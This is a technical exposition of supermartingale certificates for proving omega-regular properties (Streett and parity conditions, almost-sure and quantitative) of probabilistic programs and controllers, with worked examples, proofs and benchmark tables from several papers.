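A second chain from Kura and Unno counts down from x to 0 in steps of 1. From 0 it jumps to 2 with probability 1/2, to 4 with probability 1/4, to 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every jump lands on a finite number, but the average landing point is infinite because each possible landing point contributes 1 to the average. If B is {0} and A contains the positive numbers, V(x) = x is a generalised certificate, because nothing restricts V at 0.

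Now let B be {1} and let A contain the numbers from 2 upwards. Each countdown still passes through 1, so the property still holds. But 0 now belongs to neither set, so V must not rise there on average. V falls by one at each step down to 1, so it must be at least x − 1 at x. Its average after the jump from 0 is therefore infinite, and no generalised certificate exists.

A *lexicographic* certificate avoids this by using a list of non-negative functions. At each state in A outside B, one function on the list must fall by at least 1 on average. The functions before it must not rise on average, and those after it can change in any way. At a state in neither set, either the same condition holds or no function on the list rises on average.

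For the countdown, two functions are enough. V₁ is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere, while V₂ is 0 at 0 and x − 1 elsewhere. At 0, V₁ falls by 1, so V₂ is allowed to rise by an infinite amount on average. At 2 and above, V₁ stays at 0 and V₂ falls by 1.

Takisaka, Qing and Zhang point out in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) that this works because the list proves several simpler pairs. In the example, V₁ is a generalised certificate for the pair ({0}, {1}), and V₂ is one for ({2, 3, …}, {0, 1}). If a run visits 1 only finitely often, the first pair limits it to finitely many visits to 0. The second pair then limits it to finitely many visits to 2 and above. Kura and Unno show that lexicographic certificates can prove the same properties as their most general progress-measure supermartingales, the counterpart for parity conditions.

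Lexicographic certificates still cannot prove some true properties, including a well-known fact about random walks. A walk on the integers that moves up or down by one with equal probability returns to zero almost surely, but the expected time to get there from any other integer is infinite. Let A contain every integer except zero, and B = {0}. If a function V falls by at least 1 on average at x, then 2V(x) ≥ V(x − 1) + V(x + 1) + 2. The slope of V, meaning its increase from one integer to the next, is therefore at least 2 lower to the right of x than to the left.

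A finite list of functions has to supply such a fall at every positive integer, so at least one function supplies it at infinitely many of them. The first such function on the list never rises on average beyond some integer, because no earlier function supplies the fall there. Its slope never increases beyond that integer and drops by two infinitely often. The slope therefore becomes negative and stays negative, so the function eventually becomes negative too, which contradicts the requirement that it be non-negative.

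Kura and Unno's strongest certificate replaces the number at each state with a probability distribution over the natural numbers, an upper estimate of the distribution of N. One distribution is at most as large as another if, for every a, its probability of an outcome of a or more is no greater. At a state in A outside B, the rule mixes the distributions assigned to the possible next states according to the transition probabilities and adds one to every outcome. The result must be at most as large as the state's own distribution. At a state in neither set, the rule is the same except that it doesn't add one.

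For the toy agent, W gets 1 with probability 0.2, 2 with probability 0.16, 3 with probability 0.128 and so on, while C gets 0 with probability 1. The fixed-point argument still works with the distribution of N in place of its average. Such a certificate therefore exists exactly when N is finite almost surely from every state, which is equivalent to the property holding almost surely from every state. The fair walk has such a certificate because a distribution over finite numbers can have an infinite average.

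These *distribution-valued* certificates are complete, but Kura and Unno know of no algorithm that finds them. For the weaker kinds, they built a tool that searches for linear functions and tried it on nine small programs. It found ordinary Streett supermartingales for five of the programs, generalised ones for eight and lexicographic ones for all nine, in less than 20 seconds each. Kura and Unno supplied the invariants by hand, and the four programs on which the ordinary rule failed came from their own separating examples. The experiment therefore confirms the theory but gives little idea of how often programs written for other purposes need the stronger rules.

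### Finite chains need nothing stronger

On a finite chain, the ordinary Streett rule can prove every property that holds almost surely. We can delete the states that the chain can't reach. If the pair holds almost surely, then N is finite almost surely from each remaining state, so each state has some number k for which N is below k with probability at least one half. Because there are finitely many states, the largest of these numbers works for all of them.

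Once a run has visited A k times without reaching B, the chance that it visits A another k times before reaching B is again at most 1/2. The chance of at least 2k visits is therefore at most 1/4, the chance of at least 3k is at most 1/8, and so on. The average of N is then at most 2k, so the function h from the fixed-point argument never exceeds 2k. It can't rise by more than 2k at B, so it is an ordinary Streett supermartingale with M = 2k.

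The proof uses finiteness only to find one k that works for all states, so it also covers infinite chains where such a k exists. One example is the controller x′ = 0.5x + w with bounded noise, which spends at most seven steps above the band from any state in its invariant. For the agent with growing stretches, each state has its own k, but these values have no upper bound, so no single k works for all states.

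More generally, any generalised certificate that is bounded above on the invariant is also an ordinary one, because M can equal that bound. A continuous function has an upper bound on any closed and bounded region. So if V is continuous and the controller keeps the system in such a region, dropping the limit at B gains nothing. The stronger rules matter for systems with unbounded counters, queues, debts or logs.

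### Complete certificates made of numbers

Existing search methods look for functions that assign a single number to each state. In 2026, Abate, Ichtchenko, Giacobbe and Roy gave the first certificates for omega-regular properties that have this form and are complete on countable state spaces. Their running example is the casino from the first section, where bets are fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfavourable in debt, and the gambler must eventually stay in debt forever (A = {solvent}, B = ∅). No earlier number-valued certificate could prove this property, because the average time for a solvent gambler to first fall into debt is infinite.

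The starting point for complete certificates is a classical result, Orey's theorem. If, for some δ > 0, the chain later visits B with probability at least δ from every state in A, then the pair (A, B) holds almost surely. A run that visits A infinitely often has infinitely many chances to reach B, each succeeding with probability at least δ, so it almost surely reaches B infinitely often.

The theorem doesn't apply to the casino, because B is empty there and no run can visit it. It doesn't even cover every finite chain. In an example from the first section, a run that passes through s₃, a state in A, satisfies the pair but can't reach B from there.

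Abate and Ichtchenko fill the gap by adding a region to B. They ask for a set of states I, the invariant, and for each pair a set J inside I but outside A, with two probability conditions:

1. There is some γ > 0 such that, from every state in J, the chain returns to A with probability at most 1 − γ.
2. From every state in I, the chain later enters B, enters J or leaves I with probability one.

If the chain almost surely stays in I forever, these conditions prove that it almost surely satisfies the pair. The second condition and Orey's theorem imply that almost every run visits A only finitely often or visits B or J infinitely often. A run that visits B infinitely often satisfies the pair directly. At each visit to J, the probability of never visiting A again is at least γ, so a run that visits J infinitely often almost surely visits A only finitely often, which also satisfies the pair.

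A run may leave J, even though the paper calls it an *absorbing region*. But the same γ must hold throughout J. If the chance of never returning shrank quickly from one visit to the next, as the check-in chances did in an example in the previous section, the run could keep returning to A forever. (If the chain leaves I with positive probability, the same conditions still give a lower bound on the probability of the property.)

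Suppose the gambler in debt wins each bet with probability 0.49. Let I be all fortunes and J all debts. From a debt of k dollars, the gambler becomes solvent again with probability (49/51)ᵏ, which is at most 49/51. So γ = 2/51, and each fall into debt has about a 4% chance of being permanent. The second condition also holds, because a fair walk from a solvent fortune almost surely reaches a debt of one dollar. If the bets in debt were fair, the first condition would fail.

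### Why suitable regions always exist

By the completeness theorem, a suitable I and suitable regions J exist whenever a Streett condition holds almost surely, on any state space, including continuous ones. The proof defines I as the set of all states from which the condition holds with probability one. Along a run, the probability of satisfying the condition from the current state stays the same on average. If it starts at one, it almost surely never drops, because it can't rise above one to offset a drop. The run therefore almost surely stays in I.

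The proof defines J as the set of states in I outside A from which the chance of returning to A is at most one half. Along almost every run, the chance of returning to A tends to one if the run visits A infinitely often and to zero if it doesn't. So almost every run that visits A only finitely often ends up in J, and almost every other run in I visits B infinitely often because it satisfies the pair. The chain therefore reaches B or J with probability one from every state in I. In the casino, this definition puts debts of 18 dollars or more in J, although the set of all debts also works.

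The remaining step is to prove the two probability conditions with functions. For the first, Abate and Ichtchenko use a non-negative function V that is at least 1 on A, does not rise on average outside A, and is at most 1 − γ on J. Such a function is an upper bound on the probability of reaching A, and it exists whenever the first condition holds.

The second condition is that the chain almost surely reaches a target. Proving this is the same problem as proving almost-sure termination. Annabelle McIver and colleagues published a rule for it in 2018, and Rupak Majumdar and V. R. Sathiyanarayana proved in 2025 that the rule is complete on countable state spaces. The rule uses a function W that is zero on the target and positive elsewhere, and whose expected value does not rise before the chain reaches the target. Whenever W equals some r > 0, it must fall by at least d(r) in the next step with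 probability at least p(r). Both p and d are positive and may shrink, but not grow, as r increases.

On almost every run, W stays below some level, because it is non-negative and doesn't rise on average. Below that level, W has at least a fixed positive chance of falling by at least a fixed positive amount at each step. Eventually, W falls enough times in a row to reach zero. Unlike a ranking supermartingale, W doesn't have to fall on average, so the rule also covers the fair walk, with W(x) = |x|.

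For the casino, these two functions complete the proof:

| Fortune | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent, with s ≥ 0 dollars | 1 | s + 1 |
| In debt by k dollars | (49/51)ᵏ | 0 |

V stays the same on average while the gambler is in debt, and W does so while the gambler is solvent. W falls by one with probability 1/2 at every bet.

For a countable state space, each Streett pair therefore needs a region J, two functions like these, and the functions p and d, and all pairs share one invariant. Abate and Ichtchenko also give a version that uses an integer-valued function for the falls.

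Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. The proof defines I and J from the probabilities that a user wants to establish. No algorithm can find a certificate for every program that satisfies its property. Such an algorithm could confirm every true statement that a deterministic program returns to a given line infinitely often, which is impossible by computability theory. As of May 2026, automating the search for these certificates, even with restricted templates, was future work.

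Most neural controllers have continuous state spaces. The regions I and J and the function V for the first condition exist on these spaces, but the paper lacks a complete number-valued rule for almost-sure termination on uncountable state spaces, and this part of the theory was still missing in May 2026. One could use a ranking supermartingale for that step. It gives a valid proof where it exists, but it can't handle targets that take infinitely long to reach on average.

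### Certificates that may go negative

A certificate may also exist but lie outside the template that a computer searches. In July 2026 Takisaka and colleagues addressed one common cause, the requirement that V be non-negative everywhere. They describe a loop that runs while x ≥ 0 and subtracts 1 from x, then 2, then 3, and so on. The function V = x is non-negative at the start of each pass and falls by at least one during it, but the last pass can take it far below zero. A non-negative version, such as the larger of x + 1 and 0, is not a polynomial, so a search for polynomials would miss it.

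With randomness, simply allowing negative values at the end is unsound. Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and stops with probability 1/4 on the first pass, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. When it stops, it sets x to −4, −8, −16 and so on. The average change in x is exactly −1 on every pass, because the negative values grow as fast as the chances of stopping shrink, and x is never negative while the loop is running. Yet the loop stops with probability at most one half.

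The *lazy Streett supermartingales* of Takisaka and colleagues allow negative values under restrictions that rule out this trick. The function must be non-negative on A outside B. It may be negative in states outside both sets, but once negative it must almost surely stay negative at the next step. The function must also be a polynomial in the program's variables. It is enough for the random numbers to be bounded, but the program may use only finitely many random distributions, which can't change as it runs. The loop above breaks this rule because its chance of stopping depends on how many passes it has made. Takisaka and colleagues prove soundness by replacing the negative values with zero and raising the result to a small positive power, which gives a non-negative certificate.

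The experiments covered 170 programs, made by adding randomness in two ways to 85 deterministic verification tasks. A search for non-negative lexicographic certificates succeeded on 88 programs (52%). Searches for two lazy variants succeeded on 128 (75%) with the stricter conditions and 122 (72%) with the looser ones, and at least one of the two succeeded on 134 (79%). The stricter variant did better even though every certificate it accepts also satisfies the looser conditions. The looser conditions sometimes gave the solver a problem so complex that it ran out of time.

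The properties in the original tasks were all true, but the added randomness may have made some false, so some of the 36 failures may not be missed proofs. The programs used only polynomial operations. The soundness theorem allows arbitrary measurable updates, so it also covers a deterministic neural controller with bounded noise from a fixed distribution. However, the certificate must still be a polynomial, which excludes most neural certificates.

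Takisaka and colleagues also let the required fall on A shrink as V grows, as long as it stays positive. This is sound because V stays bounded on almost every run that visits B only finitely often, so the required fall can't shrink to zero on those runs. The fair walk then becomes provable with a single function, such as V(x) = √|x|, whose average fall at x is at least 1/(8|x|^1.5). The casino is also provable, with V = 51 + √s for a solvent gambler and V = 51 × (49/51)ᵏ for one in debt. This V falls on average at every solvent fortune and stays the same on average in debt. The experiments still required a fall of at least 1 throughout.

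Papers differ in what they call a "Streett supermartingale". Takisaka and colleagues use the name for the generalised version, which has no limit at B, and their definition includes the shrinking fall. A certificate with that name may therefore give no bound on how often B recurs relative to A, and if the fall shrinks, the average number of visits to A before B may be infinite.

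## Progress measures for parity conditions

A parity condition with priorities 1 to 2d becomes d Streett pairs, each of which needs its own certificate. Another approach works with the priorities directly and gives each state a single vector of numbers. Marcin Jurdziński's *parity progress measures* (2000) do this for graphs without probabilities. He used them to decide the winner of a parity game, in which two players move a token along the edges of a graph and one of them wins if the parity condition holds. In general, a progress measure shows how close each state is to satisfying a property of infinite runs, and every transition must change the measure in a way that forces the run towards satisfying the property. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (Jurdziński and Lazić, 2017) traces this idea to Nils Klarlund.

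Kura and Unno adapted these vectors to Markov chains with infinitely many states. They point out that in 2003 Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger used a different probabilistic version that works only for finite state spaces.

### Vectors on an ordinary graph

In a graph without probabilities, the parity condition must hold on every infinite walk. Each vertex has a priority from 1 to d, and the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often on the walk must be even. A progress measure assigns each vertex a vector of d natural numbers. Lexicographic order compares two vectors by the first component in which they differ. Along each edge that leaves a vertex of priority p, the vector of the first p components must not increase in this order, and it must decrease if p is odd.

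Suppose the toy agent works at most five steps in a row before it checks in or crashes, and it can crash at most three times in total. Give crashes priority 1, check-ins priority 2 and working steps priority 3. The parity condition then requires the agent to crash only finitely often and check in infinitely often. A suitable vector is

(crashes left, 0, working steps left),

where both counts include the current state. A working step lowers the third component without raising the others. At a check-in, the third component goes back up to five, but the comparison stops at priority 2 and ignores it. A crash lowers the first component, and the other two may then change in any way.

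To see why a progress measure proves the parity condition, suppose some walk violated it. The smallest recurring priority k would be odd, and after some point no smaller priority would appear. Every later comparison would cover at least the first k components. If a longer vector does not rise in dictionary order, neither does its beginning, so the vector of the first k components would never rise. It would also fall at each of the infinitely many visits to priority k. But a vector of natural numbers that never rises can't fall infinitely often, because its first component can fall only finitely often, after which the second can fall only finitely often, and so on.

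This version of the proof, from Kura and Unno, also covers infinite graphs. Conversely, if every walk on a finite graph satisfies the condition, a progress measure exists. For each odd priority i, let the i-th component be the largest possible number of visits to priority i before a smaller priority appears. This number is at most the number of vertices with priority i, because a walk that could visit the same such vertex twice with no smaller priority in between could repeat that loop forever and violate the condition.

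The components for even priorities can all be zero, and Jurdziński and Lazić leave them out. (They let the highest recurring priority decide, so their vectors start with the component for the highest odd priority.)

### Why a fall in expectation is not enough

The original rule applies to every edge, so it fails for the random toy agent. This agent can stay at W for another step, and the vector at W can't be lower than itself. The natural repair is to compare the current vector with the average of the next one, component by component, but with ordinary dictionary order this would allow proofs of false statements.

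The problem arises for an agent from an earlier section, whose chance of checking in is 1/4 at the first working step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. We give it the vector (0, 0, 1) while it works and (0, 0, 0) when it checks in. The third component then falls on average at every working step, from 1 to 3/4 at the first, from 1 to 8/9 at the second, and from 1 to 15/16 at the third. Yet with probability one half the agent never checks in. The components are whole numbers but their averages are not, so the average falls can shrink, and over an endless stretch of work they add up to only about 0.64.

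Kura and Unno therefore use the stricter order from their lexicographic Streett certificates. In this order, one component must fall by at least 1 and those before it must not rise. Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný introduced it in 2018 to prove termination. A move from (0.5, 0) to (0, 5) is a fall in dictionary order but not in the stricter order, because the first component falls by only 0.5 and the second rises. Without this restriction, the second component could rise at every step as long as the first fell by a tiny amount each time.

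A *progress-measure supermartingale* gives each state s a vector (r₁(s), …, r_d(s)) of non-negative real numbers. If s has priority p, the vector must satisfy the following conditions:

- If p is odd, there is a component l ≤ p with E[r_l(next) | s] ≤ r_l(s) − 1, and E[r_i(next) | s] ≤ r_i(s) for every i < l.
- If p is even, either the same holds or E[r_i(next) | s] ≤ r_i(s) for every i ≤ p.

If such a vector exists, the chain satisfies the parity condition almost surely from every state.

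For the original toy agent, with priority 3 at W and 2 at C, the vectors (0, 0, 5) at W and (0, 0, 0) at C meet these conditions. At W, the average next vector is (0, 0, 4), so the third component falls by 1 and the others stay at zero. At C, the next vector is (0, 0, 5). The third component rises by 5, which is allowed because the conditions at C constrain only the first two components.

Crashes can also be random. Suppose that at each working step the agent checks in with probability 0.2, crashes with probability 0.1, and otherwise continues. After each crash, somebody permanently repairs the fault with probability 0.5, and the agent goes back to work either way. The repaired agent behaves like the original one.

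| State | Priority | Vector | Average next vector | Components that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5) | first |
| Check-in, unrepaired | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 5) | first two |
| Work, unrepaired | 3 | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 3.5) | all three |
| Check-in, repaired | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | first two |
| Work, repaired | 3 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 4) | all three |

The first component is now the expected number of crashes left. The third is an upper bound on the expected number of working steps before the next check-in or crash. The agent therefore almost surely stops crashing eventually and checks in infinitely often, although neither the number of crashes nor the length of a stretch of work has a fixed limit.

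### The proof for random runs

The soundness proof follows the argument for graphs, with one complication. If the chain violated the parity condition with positive probability, then for some odd k, the smallest recurring priority would be k with positive probability.

At each visit to a state with odd priority k, one of the first k components falls by at least 1 on average. The *level* of the state is the position of that component. States with even priority may also have a level. On a violating run, the smallest priority k that recurs infinitely often is odd. Let l be the smallest level that recurs infinitely often, so l ≤ k. From some step n onwards, the run has no priority below k and no level below l. From then on, the component r_l never rises on average, and it falls by at least 1 on average infinitely often.

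The values of k, l and n can differ from run to run, but there are only countably many combinations, so some combination must have positive probability. For the same reason, we can fix a number b such that r_l is at most b at step n on a set of these runs with positive probability.

The averages in the definition also include runs on which a smaller level returns later, and r_l may rise there. The proof can't exclude these runs because at step n it isn't yet determined which they are. Kura and Unno instead follow r_l from step n only until the run reaches a state where r_l might rise on average, and freeze its value from then on. They start the process only on runs where r_l is at most b. The resulting process is never negative and never rises on average, so its total expected fall is at most b. On the violating runs, the process never freezes, and it falls by at least 1 on average infinitely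 often. Since these runs have positive probability, the total expected fall would be infinite, which contradicts the bound b.

The decomposition into simpler Streett pairs by Takisaka and colleagues gives a shorter proof, because it needs only the soundness of one-dimensional certificates.

### Lists inside the vector

One number per priority is sometimes not enough. The countdown chain from the previous section, which jumps from 0 to a random number with infinite mean, is an example. The requirement that it visit 1 infinitely often becomes a parity condition when state 1 has priority 2, the larger numbers have priority 3, and 0 has priority 4.

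Every priority in this chain is at least 2, so r₁ and r₂ are never allowed to rise on average. They therefore can't keep falling, which means r₃ alone would have to be a generalised Streett supermartingale for the pair ({2, 3, …}, {1}), but none exists.

A *lexicographic progress-measure supermartingale* allows each component to be a list of numbers instead of a single number. For the countdown, the third component can be the list of two functions from the previous section. The soundness proof needs little change, because joining the lists end to end gives one vector of numbers, with priorities renumbered to match.

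### Translating to and from Streett certificates

In the i-th Streett pair of a parity condition, A is the set of states with priority at most 2i − 1, and B is the set of states with priority at most 2i − 2. If each pair has a lexicographic generalised Streett supermartingale, concatenating these in the order of the pairs gives a lexicographic progress-measure supermartingale. Kura and Unno prove this by checking each priority in turn.

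A state of priority 3 belongs to neither set of the pair for i = 1, so that pair's list does not rise. For i = 2 it belongs to A but not B, so that pair's list falls. For every larger i it belongs to B, so the list may change in any way. The vector must meet these conditions at priority 3, and the same reasoning works at every other priority.

Conversely, the first 2i − 1 components of the vector form a certificate for the i-th pair. Lexicographic parity and Streett certificates of this kind therefore prove the same properties. Neither can prove that a fair random walk keeps returning to zero.

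A joint vector can still be simpler than separate certificates, because later components can rely on earlier ones. Suppose the countdown jumps from 0 only once and stays at 1 once it gets there. The vector (1, 0, 0) at 0 and (0, 0, x − 1) elsewhere, with a fourth component that is always zero, proves that the countdown reaches 1. At the jump, r₁ falls by 1, which permits the infinite average rise of r₃. A single separate function for the pair ({2, 3, …}, {1}) can't prove this because it isn't allowed to rise on average at 0, so the separate certificate would need a list of two functions.

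Translating a vector back into separate certificates also repeats components, because the certificate for each pair contains that pair's component and all the earlier ones. With three odd priorities and one function for each, the vector contains three functions, while the three certificates obtained from it contain 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The vector avoids this repetition only when the pairs are nested, as they are in a parity condition. An arbitrary Streett condition first becomes one parity condition per pair, each with its own vector, so the pairs share no components.

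### Finding the vector level by level

Kura and Unno's search algorithm builds the vector from the most important component to the least. It takes a program with finitely many locations and any number of real-valued variables, and divides the states into regions, one for each combination of location and priority. All regions start out open, which means that their conditions still need attention. For each odd priority q, starting from 1, the algorithm does the following:

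1. Close every region with priority below q, because the comparison there stops before the component for q.
2. Ask a solver for a non-negative function that does not rise on average in any open region and falls by at least 1 in as many of them as possible.
3. Add the function to the list for q and close the regions where it falls. Repeat from step 2 until the solver finds no further fall.
4. If a region with priority q is still open, report that no certificate was found. Otherwise go on to the next odd priority.

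For the toy agent, both W and C are open when q = 1. A function that doesn't rise at either state must have the same value at both, so it can't fall anywhere, and the component is zero. No state has priority 1, so the search continues. When q = 3, C is no longer open, so only the condition at W remains. The solver can then return 5 at W and 0 at C.

With random crashes, the solver can do better than the table above when q = 1. The expected number of steps before the repair is 14 at a crash, 26 at an unrepaired working step and 27 at an unrepaired check-in. This number falls by 1 on average after a step from any of these states, so the solver can close all three at once. When q = 3, only the repaired agent's working state is still open.

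Accepting whichever decreases the solver finds first does not make later steps harder, because closing a region only removes requirements on later functions. If the solver always finds a suitable function when one exists, the algorithm finds a certificate whenever there is one of the required form. This form requires the same component to determine the comparison throughout a region. Kura and Unno do not know whether this restriction excludes any provable properties.

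### Kura and Unno's experiments

The implementation searches for polynomials with unknown coefficients and passes the conditions to PolyQEnt, a solver for polynomial inequalities that must hold at infinitely many points. PolyQEnt uses Farkas' lemma for linear problems and theorems by Handelman and Putinar for polynomials of higher degree.

The nine test programs are the same as in the previous section. Five come from the 2024 paper by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy and appear below under their original labels. The table gives search times in seconds on a laptop with an Apple M3 Pro chip. "None" means the search ended without a certificate.

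| Program | Lexicographic progress measure | Lexicographic Streett | Generalised Streett | Ordinary Streett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, must revisit 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.38 | none |
| Growing stretches of work | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 | none |
| Growing stretches, variant | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.63 | none |
| Countdown, must revisit 1 | 1.55 | 1.60 | none | none |
| EvenOrNegative | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
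| PersistRW | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| RecurRW | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| GuaranteeRW | 6.17 | 9.10 | 3.57 | 4.72 |
| Temperature2 | 12.83 | 18.55 | 5.75 | 6.21 |

The joint vector was faster to find than separate lexicographic certificates on seven of the nine programs. Most differences were a fraction of a second, but on the two slowest programs it saved about a third of the time. Kura and Unno attribute the speedup to the vector having fewer components. Searching for a generalised Streett supermartingale was faster than searching for a vector on all eight programs where it succeeded, and often took about half as long. It therefore makes sense to try a single function first and move to a vector only if that fails.

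Kura and Unno left out the 2024 benchmarks with unknown parameters because their tool can't search for those parameters. They describe a way to search for an invariant in each round and intersect the results, but the tool does not yet include it. The tool also handles only random choices with finitely many outcomes, though supporting continuous noise would need no new theory.

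## When the property holds with probability below one

The certificates described so far prove that a property holds with probability one. Many usable systems have no such certificate because they fail on a small fraction of runs. A *quantitative* certificate proves the weaker claim that the property holds with probability at least p.

### Small risks over an infinite run

If the probability of leaving the safe set is at least some δ > 0 at every step, an infinite run almost surely leaves it, because the probability of staying inside for n steps is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million, the process leaves within ten million steps with probability above 99.99%. Such a δ typically exists when the noise is unbounded and the safe set is bounded, as it did for the controller with Gaussian noise.

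Tkachev and Abate (2012) prove a general version in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*. It applies when the safe set is closed and bounded and the transition kernel varies continuously with the state. The probability of staying safe forever is then zero from every state, unless the safe set contains a non-empty *absorbing* subset, which the process never leaves once inside.

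They also show that a guarantee of probability one can be fragile. Suppose a system stays safe forever. If at each step, with probability δ, it instead makes a random jump that can land outside the safe set, its probability of staying safe forever drops from one to zero for any δ > 0.

### A barrier condition that proved too much

Control engineers often prove safety with a *barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In a system without noise, h may shrink no faster than in proportion to its own value, so at worst it decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

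*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this condition to noisy systems in continuous time. It required the average rate of change of h to be at least −h(x) wherever h is positive. A theorem in the paper stated that the system then stays safe forever with probability one.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a fair random walk. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. Brownian motion has no drift, so the average rate of change of h is zero, which is more than −x for every positive x. The condition holds, yet a Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative at any given later time with probability one half. One that starts at a positive number also becomes negative eventually, with probability one.

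The original proof split time into intervals at the successive moments when h crosses a fixed level, and proved the claim on each interval by induction. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. All the splitting moments therefore coincide, and the intervals never cover any later time. So and colleagues cite five later works that used the guarantee.

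A related condition does give probability one. It uses a *reciprocal* barrier function, which tends to infinity at the boundary and whose average growth is suitably limited. A new proof by So and colleagues replaces the old one, which used the same induction. In terms of h, the condition requires a push away from the boundary that grows roughly like σ²/h, where σ is the strength of the noise in h. With constant noise, a push of h^(−1/2) is too weak even though it grows without limit, and the process reaches the boundary with positive probability. A motor with limited force can't meet the condition unless the noise dies out near the boundary.

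### Staying in a region, and succeeding there

The 2025 paper on quantitative certificates by Abate and colleagues relaxes the supporting invariant. The process may now leave the set I with some probability, and I is then called a *stochastic invariant*. A proof that the property holds with probability at least p has two parts:

- The process stays in I forever with probability at least p.
- Almost every run that stays in I forever satisfies the property.

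For the second part, Streett supermartingales whose inequalities hold on I are enough. If we freeze the chain as soon as it leaves I and add all states outside I to B, the inequalities still hold, because V doesn't change in a frozen state. Almost every run of the frozen chain therefore satisfies the enlarged pair. Runs that never leave I are the same in both chains and never visit the added states, so almost all of them satisfy the original pair.

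The first part needs another non-negative function, V₀, which does not increase on average in one step from any state in I and is at least 1 everywhere outside I. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most V₀(start).

This follows from an inequality that *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) credits to Jean Ville's work of 1939. Suppose we follow V₀ along a run and freeze its value when the run first leaves I. The expected value never rises, so after n steps it is at most V₀(start). It is also at least the probability that the run has left I by then, because V₀ is at least 1 on the runs that have left and non-negative on the others. The probability of leaving within n steps is therefore at most V₀(start) for every n, and so is the probability of ever leaving.

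More generally, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at v ever reaches a level c is at most v/c. This bound can also be used to set an alarm threshold for a running system.

Abate and Ichtchenko note that the probability of leaving I, as a function of the current state, itself meets both conditions on V₀. The rule for V₀ is therefore complete, meaning that for any I, some V₀ gives this probability exactly.

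### A biased random walk

Consider a walk on the integers that steps up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. It starts at 10, and 0 is unsafe. Let I be the positive integers and V₀(x) = (2/3)ˣ. The expected next value is

0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)ˣ = (2/3)ˣ,

so V₀ stays the same on average. At 0 it equals 1, and below 0 it is larger. The walk therefore reaches 0 with probability at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

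This bound is exact, because V₀ tends to zero on the runs that survive. Starting at 20 would reduce the risk to 0.03%. The walk can reach 0 from every positive integer, so the safe set has no absorbing subset. Survival is still likely because the safe set is unbounded and the probability of reaching 0 falls as the walk climbs. The runs that fail reach 0 after only 50 steps on average.

We can add a recurrence property, so that the walk must never touch 0 and must be at 100 or above infinitely often. A visit to 0 sets a permanent flag in the state. In the Streett pair, A contains all flagged states and all states below 100, and B contains the rest. On I, we define V(x) = 100 − x for x below 100 and V(x) = 0 for x at or above 100. V falls by 0.2 on average below 100 and rises by at most 0.4 on average in B. Almost every run that stays positive therefore has the recurrence property, and the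 combined property holds with probability at least 98.2%.

### Two certificates from 2025

Abate and colleagues combine V₀ with one Streett supermartingale for each pair of a deterministic Streett automaton. At the same conference, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues presented a certificate built on a different automaton (*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, 2025).

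A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* may have several moves to choose from at first, but once it enters a certain part of its state space, every move is determined. It accepts a run that visits marked states infinitely often. To keep the product a Markov chain, the certificate includes a rule that makes each choice based on the product's current state.

For the property "p eventually holds forever", for example, the automaton has to guess when p has failed for the last time. It rejects a run that satisfies the property if it guesses too early, and rejects every run if it never guesses. A poor rule for guessing therefore weakens the lower bound on the probability but can't make it false.

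Henzinger and colleagues use one function for recurrence and one for safety. The safety function U must be at least 0 at states from which the automaton can no longer accept, and at most some η < 0 at the start. Wherever U ≤ 0, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and its change in one step must always lie within a fixed interval of length M. The probability of failure is then at most exp(8ηε/M²).

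For the biased walk, U(x) = −x satisfies the safety conditions with η = −10, ε = 0.2 and M = 2. The bound is e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, close to the exact 1.7%. They are close because this rule also applies Ville's inequality, here to exp(8εU/M²). By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for random variables with a limited range, this function does not rise on average. For the walk it equals e^(−0.4x), which is nearly the same as (2/3)ˣ, or about e^(−0.405x).

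A search over linear functions can therefore produce an exponential bound. However, U must fall steadily and its steps must be bounded, so a linear U can't be used when the noise is Gaussian. The rule for V₀ has neither restriction.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on a walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1. The walk stops permanently if it exceeds 100. They also tested a version in which the tool had to find a controller to counteract upward noise. With linear functions, the tool certified all eleven combinations of system and property at a probability of 0.9999, taking 0.35 to 172 seconds for each.

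Abate and colleagues also computed upper bounds by certifying a lower bound for the negated property. The table shows two of their examples, both with a gambler who wins each one-dollar bet with probability 0.51. In one, the gambler starts with 10 dollars and the property is ruin, which has a true probability of 0.670. In the other, the gambler starts with 50 dollars and must reach 100 before falling below 10, which has a true probability of about 0.828.

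| Degree of polynomial | Ruin: certified range | Time | Reaching 100: certified range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380–0.671 | 9 s | 0.610–1.000 | 5 s |
| 3 | 0.545–0.671 | 10 s | 0.709–0.974 | 7 s |
| 4 | 0.601–0.671 | 24 s | 0.776–0.908 | 12 s |
| 5 | 0.621–0.671 | 88 s | 0.807–0.880 | 59 s |

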